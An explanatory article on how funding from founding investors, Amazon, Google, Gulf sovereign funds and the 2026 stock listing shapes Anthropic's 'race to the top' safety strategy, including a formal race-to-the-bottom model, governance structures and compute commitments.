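# Commercial and investment pressures on Anthropic's race to the top strategy

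## 2021 to 2024: why the strategy needs money, and where the first billions came from

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in January 2021 after disagreements over AI safety. Two of them, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, run it as chief executive and president. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models that it sells to businesses, programmers and the general public. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026.

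Anthropic builds advanced AI even though it regards the technology as a possible threat to human survival. Part of its justification is what Dario Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which a lab that has strong safety practices and also succeeds commercially leads its rivals to match those practices. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because a careful company would fall behind. Pursuing a race to the top takes a great deal of money, and critics argue that seeking that money has turned Anthropic from a safety lab into an ordinary competitor.

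### The argument, step by step

The argument is scattered over Anthropic's essays and Amodei's interviews. Put together, it is a chain of five steps:

1. Stay at the frontier, meaning build models at or near the highest level of capability of the day.
2. Earn revenue from those models.
3. Show in this way that safety and sales are compatible.
4. See rivals copy the safety practices, because customers, employees and the public come to expect them.
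5. Use the standing of a leading company to influence the rules that bind everyone.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest defence of the first step. The company argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One of its examples was Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written set of principles. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers who study a model's internals or change its training have to develop the model in-house.

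Anthropic noted that the computation going into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and it expected roughly a thousandfold increase over the following five years. Chips get cheaper much more slowly than that. So the first step needs capital most directly, for compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run the models. The second step needs more compute, since every paying customer uses it too. The last two steps cost little, but a company that has dropped out of the race has a hard time setting an example for those still in it. Anthropic therefore has to spend the money first, for a benefit that comes later and depends on what other companies decide to do.

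Anthropic's essay does not discuss investors or revenue. It comes closest to the third step when it remarks that other developers may have a reason to invest in alignment research if it makes models more valuable to people. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak found this gap troubling in *Anthropic*, a public note on the essay. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei has addressed the question about other labs more than the one about incentives. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said the aim was to set an example that pushes other companies to do the right thing, so that Anthropic need not be the only good actor.

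### Did rivals copy the safety frameworks?

Anthropic's favourite example of the race to the top is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published in September 2023. The policy requires the company to have stronger safeguards in place when a model passes a threshold of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both share the policy's basic structure of dangerous-capability tests, thresholds and matching safeguards.

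But governments wanted such policies too. Britain asked the leading companies to set out their policies on "responsible capability scaling" before the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023. OpenAI announced its preparedness team and promised a policy only days before that summit, and Google DeepMind published its framework days before the follow-up summit in Seoul. The political deadlines explain this timing at least as well as admiration for a competitor does.

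The two explanations are hard to separate because Anthropic's policy staff were promoting such policies to British and American officials during the same months. If officials picked up the idea from Anthropic and pressed it on everyone else, then Anthropic did change its rivals' behaviour, but through the fifth step rather than the fourth. The commercial part of the argument looks weakest, because Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2023 was about $41 million, too little for anyone at OpenAI or Google to conclude that caution was winning customers. The frameworks are decent evidence that rivals can follow a frontier lab's example, but almost no evidence that they do so for profit.

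Some safety researchers also disliked what had spread. A company can rewrite a voluntary policy when the policy becomes expensive, they argued, and its existence gives governments a reason to put off binding rules. (Anthropic's own later rewriting belongs to 2026.)

### A model of the race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of the opposing mechanism, predates Anthropic. It describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

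A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much each team minds another team winning. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second best. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can still overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and that is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. If it holds back, it gets (1 − e)s. Holding back is at least as good so long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can afford that much safety and no more:

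s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

The maximum capability μ does not appear in this formula when Δ is an absolute gap. It determines how large the gaps tend to be. (With Δ as a share of the range from 0 to μ, the formula becomes s = μΔ/e.)

If μ = 1, e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win only by dropping its safety level to 0.1, for a payoff of 0.1. It gets the same payoff (half of 0.2) by letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by racing. If the leader chose 0.3, the second team could win with a safety level of 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. Standing aside would give it only 0.15, so it would race. If the lead is 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to race.

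For Anthropic, then, more money could raise or lower safety. Money that lengthens the lead of a careful front-runner increases safety. But from 2021 to early 2024 Anthropic was mostly chasing OpenAI, and in the model a chaser that narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the safety of the team in front. Extra entrants also raise the risk. With the same μ and e, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of about 42 percent with two teams, 53 percent with three and 67 percent with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related theoretical result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence for the claim in its title, from a two-player race experiment.

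The 2013 model is simplified, as the paper acknowledges. All its teams have the same preferences, so it cannot represent a lab that cares more about avoiding disaster than the others do. Teams also choose only once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, firms can sustain a slowdown by watching each other, though this gets harder when a firm can build a large private lead before its rival can respond. The 2013 model also leaves out regulators and safety techniques that one team could invent and the rest could adopt cheaply.

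Its most important omission is customers. In the model, safety only slows developers down, whereas the race to the top relies on safety also attracting business. If buyers pay for safety and their money restores a fraction k of the speed lost to it, the score becomes c − (1 − k)s, and the same reasoning gives s = Δ/((1 − k)e). With k = 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.1 can maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. As k approaches 1, the competitive disadvantage of caution disappears, so Anthropic's strategy in effect depends on k being large.

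How much customers will pay for safety probably depends on the kind of safety. A bank will pay for a model that does not invent figures or leak its files. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen, since most of that harm would fall on other people. Customers are therefore least likely to pay for protection against the catastrophic risks that Anthropic cites as its reason to exist. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safety can be profitable where the market, or fear of costly regulation, demands it, but warns that fierce competition may distort the calculation.

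### The founding investors

Anthropic's first money came largely from people who shared its worries. It raised $124 million in May 2021 from investors including Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds research on existential risk, and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has given heavily to the same cause. Tallinn has since written that, as he understood it, the founders did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in the initial strategy.

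He has also accepted that "why invest in it if you fear it?" is a fair criticism. He answers that founders this prominent would have found the money anyway, in most cases from venture capitalists, and that he spends his gains on AI safety. Wei Dai, a computer scientist in his circle, turned down a chance to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or become biased in its favour.

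The next, larger round raised $580 million in April 2022. Of that, $500 million came from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which went bankrupt that November. When the bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers. FTX had bought non-voting shares, which carry a claim on the company's value but generally no vote. Amazon and Google would later hold non-voting stakes too. In 2023, Spark Capital, a conventional venture investor, made the biggest investment in that year's round, and its partner Yasmin Razavi joined the board.

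Non-voting shares were one protection against investors, and the company's legal form was meant to be another. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. It has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives its directors much stronger legal grounds for a decision that costs shareholders money than an ordinary company's directors have.

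The second part is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and have the authority to elect a majority of its board. How much control this gives them in practice became a serious question only when the investments grew larger.

### What Amazon and Google bought

Investments in Anthropic grew abruptly in the autumn of 2023. In September, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion, starting with $1.25 billion. In October, Google invested $500 million and committed another $1.5 billion over time. The two pledges totaled more than eight times what Anthropic had raised in its first two funding rounds. Amazon invested the remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024 and added another $4 billion that November, bringing its total to $8 billion.

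| Investor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | May 2021 | $124 million |
| FTX and others | April 2022 | $580 million |
| Amazon | September 2023 to March 2024 | $4 billion |
| Google | from October 2023 | $500 million, plus $1.5 billion committed |
| Amazon | November 2024 | $4 billion |

Amazon's money came as convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares in the borrower. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon can convert the notes into stock at roughly $2.09 or $5.05 per share, depending on the year it lent the money. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, so the notes that convert at the lower price were then worth about forty times what Amazon paid.

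The sources differ on the form of Google's stake in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) described Google's holding in June 2026 as roughly 14 percent in straight equity, while Technopolis News traced it partly to converted notes. Both can be right if those notes had already converted.

Amazon and Google had commercial reasons to invest beyond the capital gain. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that both companies rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI that competes with it. Amazon's terms made its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic's primary cloud provider and allowed it to sell Claude to its customers. Amazon also wanted a major AI developer to train models on Amazon's own chips, as an alternative to Nvidia's. And it needed a strong model to compete with Microsoft, its main rival in cloud computing, which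 had OpenAI's.

Google wanted a large customer for its cloud and its own AI chips, and it too offered Claude through its cloud. Since Google DeepMind builds its own frontier models, the investment was also a hedge. Much of the money invested in Anthropic came back as payment for computing.

A stake like Google's also affects enmity (e) in the race model, because a company that owns part of its rival minds losing to it a little less. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, analyzed a related case in which the winner of the race gives away a share of its profits. If every firm values the donated part as highly as its own winnings, a pledge of half the profits halves e, which in the example above would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Google's 14 percent stake would reduce e slightly, but it would not reduce the enmity between Anthropic and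 OpenAI, where the race was most intense.

The deals gave both cloud companies a strong interest in Claude being as capable as possible, since capability is the main reason customers buy a model and use data centre capacity to run it. The companies also had some interest in Claude being reliable, but no obvious reason to care whether OpenAI copied Anthropic's safety policies.

### Claude 3 and the promise not to push the frontier

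On March 4, 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version, Opus, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the common benchmarks. This surprised some of the company's early supporters, who had understood that Anthropic would keep up with the frontier but not advance it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, accusing the leadership of repeatedly giving early investors, staff and others the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, then releasing Opus and later systems without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

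People had grounds for that belief because they could easily take the company's early conduct for a policy. Anthropic had trained the first Claude by the summer of 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a dangerous race. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress, and that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed.

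The passage describes what the company had done and why, but it makes no promise. The same essay warns that excessive caution would leave safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. The commitments it announced for the near future were instead to develop models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met.

The evidence for a more explicit promise is testimony, most of it second-hand. Moskovitz reportedly came away believing that Anthropic had a definite policy of not advancing the frontier. When a critic later asked several employees about this, some replied that it had never been an explicit commitment, only something like the company's de facto priority a couple of years earlier. No document containing such a promise has become public.

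One document, a pitch deck for Anthropic's next funding round, does suggest otherwise. The deck, which the news site TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, asked investors to fund an attempt to lead the field. In it, the company proposed to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available, and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

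Defenders also argue that Claude 3 pushed the frontier only a little, since GPT-4 was a year old when it appeared and Opus beat GPT-4 by modest margins. Some also say that critics overrate the harm of speeding up AI progress a little. If everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on capabilities, they argue, the main effect is to leave that work to people who worry less. One employee who joined in 2021 has written that commercial success can be part of a good safety strategy, and that he would have resigned if the company had crossed any of the lines he wrote down for himself.

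These arguments defend the release of Claude 3 better than they defend what early supporters say they heard from the leadership. Most likely, the leadership did talk in 2021 and 2022 about staying just behind the frontier, meant this as a description of current priorities, and did little to correct listeners who took it for a pledge. By 2023 the plan had become hard to finance. A lab that intends to be second best can raise a few hundred million dollars from people who share its fears, but the pitch deck was aimed at investors without that reason to accept second place.

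## 2025: a release deadline and the leaked memo on Gulf investment

In mid-February 2025, Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet when senior members of its safety team warned Dario Amodei on Slack that, without the right safeguards, the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. Bloomberg Businessweek reported the episode that May in a profile of Amodei.

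The Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but they would be unreliable and no more detailed than what a search engine would find. An ASL-3 model could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge to build or use such a weapon. Every model Anthropic had released until then was at ASL-2 or below. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached ASL-3, the company would have needed stronger defences against theft and against users who trick a model into giving dangerous answers. Until it had them, it would have had to weaken the model, block some answers or delay the release.

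The employees who test for such dangers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They set up in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts, and Amodei joined by video. The testers offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours to keep the release on schedule. Amodei told them they would do a bad job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it on February 24, a little late. The funding round raised $3.5 billion in March at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025).

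Amodei called the delay "painful". He chose better testing over a deadline while investors were waiting, but the delay lasted only days. The tests did not show a need for new safeguards, so he never had to tell those investors that a finished product would go unsold until the company had built them. He is also the main source for his own role. Somewhat better evidence came later that May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had been preparing for months.

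Customers do pay for some kinds of safety. In the same profile, the chief executive of the insurer AIG said he had picked Anthropic for its focus on trustworthiness and on citing data sources accurately.

In April 2025, Anthropic was on track for $2 billion in annual revenue but was not profitable. Amodei thought training a single leading model could eventually cost $100 billion. "You can't really fight the market head-on," he told a magazine. In July, he told his staff in a memo that later leaked about investment from the Gulf, a source of money many of them would dislike.

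### Saudi money and the FTX shares

Anthropic had already faced the question of Gulf investment in early 2024, when FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its stake of about 8 percent in the company. The Amodeis did not take part in the negotiations but had the right to challenge a buyer, and they told the bankers they would not accept Saudi Arabia. The Block, citing CNBC, reported that executives gave national security as the reason. They did not object to other sovereign wealth funds, and PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE) among the acceptable ones. A company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state funds, then bought the largest block of shares for about $500 million.

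So an Emirati state fund indirectly owned part of Anthropic more than a year before the memo. Press accounts that called the memo a reversal of Anthropic's refusal to take Saudi money overlooked this stake, and the company had never ruled out money from the UAE. The change in 2025 was that Anthropic sought the money for itself, whereas the 2024 proceeds had gone to FTX's creditors.

In October 2024, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI could do. He argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, because otherwise authoritarian states might overpower them or use the technology to abuse their own people.

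### The memo's reasoning

Oladimeji (2025) reports in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* that Amodei posted the memo on July 20, 2025. WIRED obtained the memo and published it within days.

His argument starts from an estimate that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East. He wrote that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder" to stay on the frontier, which is a weaker claim than saying the company could not stay there. How much harder it would be is a guess, and the rest of his argument depends on it being much harder.

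Anthropic's CEO acknowledged that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar and that this would enrich "dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He called this a real downside and said he was "not thrilled" about it, but he thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

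Amodei distinguished accepting Gulf investment from building data centres in the region, which he continued to oppose because he considered it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control of AI hardware. A state can seize a data centre on its own soil, or threaten to, but a shareholder has no such hold over the company's models. He therefore wanted investment that was "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", giving the investor no leverage. He thought selling Claude to customers in the Gulf was clearly good, provided that Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its usage policy.

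Amodei did not think this line was secure. He wrote that an investor who might join the next round has "some soft power", because a company that hopes for more money finds it harder to say no. He worried that he might not get the largest sums "without agreeing to some of these other things", a passage that *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) also quotes.

Last, Amodei explained why Anthropic should take money that he would have preferred no American lab to take. Rivals were gaining an advantage by building closer ties with Gulf governments. An Emirati state fund was backing OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre project, and that May the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia had accompanied President Trump on a tour of the region, without Amodei. He called this a race to the bottom that the United States had failed to prevent, which left Anthropic "stuck with it as an individual company".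 In his view, it is consistent to campaign for a rule that binds everyone and, after losing, decline to follow it alone. He thought Anthropic should close some of the gap with its rivals "while remaining less objectionable" than they were.

### How far the last step reaches

This reasoning is sound for some rules. For example, a country can favour a treaty against a weapon while keeping its own stock of that weapon until the others sign. A refusal by Anthropic would also have done little to keep AI profits out of Abu Dhabi. MGX, the emirate's AI investment company, has since put money into xAI and co-led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI.

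But the reasoning also applies to safety. If several rivals sell models that will help with a biological weapon, anyone who wants that help can go to them, so Anthropic's own safeguards prevent less harm, and someone at the company can argue for dropping them. Anthropic had written a version of this argument into its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, the policy allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to regulate.

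Amodei did not apply the last step to data centres. OpenAI had announced a large data-centre project in Abu Dhabi that May, and he still refused to build there. He therefore accepts doing what rivals do only when the harm Anthropic would add is small. That condition separates Gulf investment from most cuts to safety, because selling shares to Qatar does not make Claude more dangerous, while a badly tested release adds a new danger whatever rivals have released. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic itself judges how small the harm is, at a time when it wants the money. It also measures "less objectionable" against rivals, so its standard drops when theirs do.

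The memo conflicts most with the race to the top, which depends on Anthropic adopting safety rules before its rivals do. If Anthropic dropped every rule that rivals had declined to follow, it would have no example left to set. A defender could answer that a company can afford to set only a few such examples and should choose ones that have some chance of spreading. No rival was likely to give up Gulf capital because Anthropic had, and few customers would have paid more for Claude because of it. This is probably true, but any company in a race to the bottom could make the same argument about its own precautions, in some cases correctly.

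### The charge of hypocrisy

Amodei predicted a "comms headache" and complained that outsiders were always looking for hypocrisy but were "very stupid" about substance. The reaction was much as he expected. Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic Saying It’s Okay* treated the memo as proof that even companies that had built their reputations on ethics were abandoning it to pay for infrastructure.

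The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) makes a more detailed case. In May 2026, Anthropic had published a policy paper that urged the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, with China as the main example, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. The UAE allows no political parties or free press. MGX's chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security and intelligence chief, and a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab has placed him at the centre of several hacking and surveillance operations. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's case against authoritarianism look more like "a cynical policy position" than sincere conviction, though he agrees with the company about restricting chip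 exports to China.

Amodei's distinction between money and machines answers part of this. His 2024 essay was about who sets the terms for powerful AI, and a small shareholder does not. But the distinction cannot explain Anthropic's refusal of Saudi investors, since a Saudi fund buying from FTX would also have held only non-voting shares. If national security was a reason to turn that buyer away, it is at least as good a reason to turn away a fund whose chair runs an intelligence service.

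Anthropic has said little in reply to the memo's critics. A spokesperson told Benzinga in 2025 that the company believes in sharing the benefits of AI and serves the Middle East commercially under its usage policy. The statement covered customers but not ownership, which the critics were asking about. Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept.

### What the Gulf funds bought

The first investment by a Gulf fund came about six weeks after the memo. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), was among the significant investors that Anthropic listed in September 2025. MGX was one of five co-leaders of the round that Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026. The investor list that Anthropic (2026) published in May includes MGX but not QIA, although QIA (2026) announced the same day that it had invested for a third consecutive time.

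| Round | Total raised | Valuation | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (co-leader), QIA |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |

Anthropic's announcements don't include the amounts the Gulf funds invested, and they mention no board seats or special rights for them. bne IntelliNews' *Qatar backs AI firm Anthropic in $13bn Series F* (2025) also reports that the size of Qatar's first stake was undisclosed.

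A later figure makes it possible to estimate MGX's holding. The fund bought more shares in the November 2026 listing, and Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that its stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day's trading. The Associated Press put the value of the whole company that day at roughly $1.75 trillion, so MGX must have owned more than 1 percent of it. Had it paid February's price for everything, the stake would have cost around $6 billion and come to about 1.5 percent. At May's price throughout, it would be a little under 3 percent. (Both estimates ignore the shares from the listing.)

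These numbers cast some doubt on the memo's first step. The three rounds raised $108 billion in total, and MGX probably contributed a small fraction of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. The Gulf money was useful, but Anthropic could very likely have stayed on the frontier until then without it. Amodei, who thought the company could hardly do without that money, could not have known this in July 2025, when sales were a small fraction of what they would become. The company has also since committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute.

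A stake of a few percent gives an investor little formal power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as giving control to the founders, through a special class of shares, and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Soft power is harder to rule out. QIA has invested in three consecutive rounds and MGX has kept adding to its stake, the kind of repeat investment that Amodei said would make refusals harder. The listing should weaken their influence, because Anthropic can now raise money from anyone who buys shares. But the Gulf funds may also be customers. The Intercept found internet records indicating that MGX and its founding partner G42, an Emirati AI company that Tahnoun also chairs, had set up their systems to give staff access to Claude. If either relationship influenced Anthropic, the most likely sign would be reluctance to criticise the UAE in public. The May 2026 policy paper is consistent with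 such reluctance, but Anthropic's policy work had concentrated on China well before either fund invested.

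## 2026: what Amazon, Google and the stock market can demand

Amazon and Google each own far more of Anthropic than the Gulf funds do, and they also rent it much of its compute. Outsiders knew little about the terms of these deals until October 2026, when Anthropic filed its prospectus and many of the underlying contracts. An investor could influence the company by outvoting its managers or by attaching conditions to the money it provides. Managers might also do what they think investors want without being asked, because they fear a falling share price or a bill the company cannot pay.

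### Who can outvote whom

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Only Classes A and N carry a claim on the company's value.

| Class | Holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote together |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
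| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

The founders' control comes from a single Class F share, which new stock cannot dilute. They keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two limits on this control. If most of the founders cannot agree, the company through which they vote must cast its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders. The share also disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that until then they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

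The trust's share has no expiry date. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority of the board. The head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist hold four of the five trustee seats, and the fifth is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

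Choosing directors also gives trustees only indirect influence over whether a model is released. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to defer to the board on such a question (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Trustees who objected to a release could replace directors, who could then overrule or replace the chief executive, but the model might be released before they had done so.

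Under an agreement with California's attorney general, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This gives OpenAI a stronger written safeguard than Anthropic on this point, and OpenAI adopted it through a regulator, with no example from Anthropic to copy.

AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic has since published them. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights.

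Any one founder can therefore block the trust's removal, and outside investors cannot remove it by themselves. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back a model for more tests, the founders and employees could together neutralise them. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

Voting is the weakest way for Amazon and Google to influence Anthropic, because their shares gain votes only when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Nobody has reported either company using a vote to change a safety decision. The trust protects the mission from outside shareholders much better than from the founders, since the protection lasts only if the founders want it to.

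### The spring 2026 deals

In March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. In April, Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares and offered up to $15 billion more. Both companies had already been investing in Anthropic since 2023.

The later funding from Google and Amazon is conditional. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Google's depends partly on compute agreements with other suppliers and partly on Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the funding tied to it. Amazon provides its funding in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements.

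A revenue target makes caution more expensive. If Anthropic holds back a model, it loses sales, and if it loses enough of them, it also temporarily loses access to Google's money. Amazon's milestones add pressure less directly. They reward Anthropic for taking on more capacity, which gives it more reason to train and sell models that use that capacity.

Outsiders cannot tell how close Anthropic is to missing a target. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blacked out both Google's revenue figures and Amazon's units of capacity in the published contracts. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets. These targets cover a whole year of sales, so a delay of a few weeks would barely affect the total.

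The conditional money has also become less important to Anthropic, which could continue without it. Anthropic had drawn none of Google's extra money by the end of June. Google's offer shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, and the final terms of the listing included such a purchase, for about $10 billion. That could leave about $25 billion of conditional money from Amazon and Google together. Anthropic already had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing.

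Amazon and Google have more leverage as sales channels. Anthropic made about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through cloud providers' marketplaces, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). That is around $14.6 billion. The marketplaces bill the customers, take a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A cloud provider that wanted a faster release could press Anthropic for one without any clause in a funding agreement. There is no public evidence that one has done so, though such a conversation would probably stay private.

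### Why Amazon's stake is above its cap

The agreements limit Amazon to 12 percent of Anthropic and Google to 14.99 percent. Shortly before the listing, Anthropic projected that Google would own 13.7 percent afterwards, which is within its limit, but that Amazon would own 14.7 percent, which is above its limit.

The most likely reason for the gap is that each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon still held $6.2 billion of its older convertible notes because turning them into shares would have taken it past 12 percent, and a waiver would let it convert them. Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's notes as already converted for practical purposes. (Their rising value produced most of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported for the first half of the year, even though the business was generating cash.) The contract and the projection may also use different methods of counting Anthropic's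 shares. EconoTimes reports the projection without explaining the gap.

Because Amazon can lift the limit itself, the limit does little to protect Anthropic and probably exists for Amazon's own legal or accounting reasons. Lifting it gives Amazon a larger claim on Anthropic's value but no additional votes.

If Amazon keeps its cap, it can hold the excess as interest-free notes. When the older notes fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Amazon can therefore collect even if Anthropic has no cash to spare, but $6.2 billion is small compared with what Anthropic owes Amazon for computing.

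### The minimum-spend commitments

Anthropic has signed three very large minimum-spend commitments, each of which requires it to pay a supplier a set sum even if it uses less capacity than that sum covers. The figures below come from the prospectus as amended on November 2, 2026. The last column spreads each sum evenly from mid-2026 to the end of the contract.

| Supplier | Minimum | Runs through | Rough average per year |
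|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $17.1 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $11.2 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | June 2033 | $6.4 billion |
| Total | $276.2 billion | | $35 billion |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts from the start of each contract and gets about $34 billion a year. Both numbers are rough averages. The actual payments will be uneven because the suppliers have to build the capacity before Anthropic pays for it.

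Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $33 billion at a yearly rate. The three minimums would take more than all of that. But revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. At the third-quarter rate, the minimums come to about half of revenue.

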